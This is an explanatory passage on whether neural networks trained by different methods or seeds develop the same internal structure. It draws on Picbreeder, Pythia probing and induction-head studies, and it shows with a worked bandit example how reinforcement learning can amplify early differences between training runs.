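Kumar and colleagues (2025) compared small networks that draw a picture by converting the coordinates of each pixel into a colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they found interesting. They trained the others with SGD to draw the same pictures.

The Picbreeder and SGD networks produced almost identical outputs, but their internal structures were very different. In the Picbreeder network that draws a skull, changing a single weight could open and close the mouth. Changing weights in the SGD network tended to distort the picture in ways that didn't correspond to its parts. Kumar and colleagues call the SGD network's representation fractured and entangled.

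The comparison between Picbreeder and SGD networks is strong evidence that representations can depend on how a network was found. It is weaker evidence about ordinary variation between runs, because it compares two very different searches rather than two seeds of SGD. The Picbreeder networks had also produced a long series of other pictures along the way, while the SGD networks were trained on the finished picture from the start. This difference in history may matter as much as the difference in algorithm.

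Other evidence suggests that different SGD runs produce networks with much in common internally. In 2015, Yixuan Li and colleagues compared image networks trained from different starting weights and found that some features recurred reliably and others did not. Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to extract seven kinds of information, such as parts of speech and the topic of a text, from Pythia's hidden values. The probes did about equally well for every seed and improved at the same stages of training.

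Probes show that networks from different runs contain similar information, but not that they organise it in the same way. Kumar and colleagues' networks differ in how they organise information, so a probe might miss the difference.

Induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, are a more specific case. Van der Wal and colleagues note that the Pythia models begin to improve at about 2 billion tokens, close to the point where Olsson and colleagues had seen induction heads form in other models. They conclude that core functions emerge at a consistent stage, whatever the model's size or seed.

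However, they inferred this by comparing their timings with other studies and did not track the heads in all 50 runs. Baherwani and colleagues found that copying in a particular prompt can appear at very different times in these same models, or not at all. Both findings could be right if a basic form of the mechanism appears reliably but harder prompts need several more heads to work together. Different runs may then produce the same kinds of components but combine them less completely in some models than in others.

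### When a model shapes its own training data

All the experiments on repeated runs so far used training data that was fixed before training began. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a model acts, receives a reward and becomes more likely to repeat the rewarded actions. Its actions determine which examples it learns from later, so a small early difference between runs can grow.

Suppose action A always gives a reward of 0.5, while action B gives 1 with 60% probability and 0 otherwise, so B is better on average. A learner tries each action once, then always takes the one with the higher average reward so far, choosing B if they are equal. If B's average ever falls below 0.5, the learner switches to A and never returns, because it gets no new information about B.

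The number of B's wins minus its losses is a random walk that goes up with probability 0.6 and down with probability 0.4. The chance that it ever falls below zero is 0.4/0.6, so two thirds of runs settle permanently on the worse action and the rest stay with the better one. If the learner could see the outcome of both actions each time, it would eventually identify B as better in every run. Trying both actions now and then would have the same effect, so how much the path matters depends on how much the learner explores.

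Methods that adjust probabilities gradually don't lock in so completely, but they can be very slow to change. Let p be the probability of the better of two actions and Δ its advantage in average reward. For the usual way of turning a model's scores into probabilities, gradient flow on the expected reward gives

dp/dt = Δp²(1 − p)².

When p starts small, the better action takes about 1/(Δp) time to become common, so an action that starts ten times rarer takes about ten times as long. Real training also depends on which behaviours are sampled. A behaviour with a probability of one in a million has only about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 attempts, and training can't reward it if it never appears.

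Results in reinforcement learning vary a great deal between seeds. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings on a simulated running task. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. The experiment doesn't show how much of the variation arose because each network's behaviour affected the data it later trained on, since the starting weights and the randomness of the simulation also differed between runs.

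Language models can enter the same loop when they train on their own answers or reasoning. Differences from pretraining could then grow. If one pretrained model occasionally uses a skill and another never does, as with copying in the smallest Pythia models, reinforcement learning can strengthen the skill only in the first, because the second never produces an example to reward.
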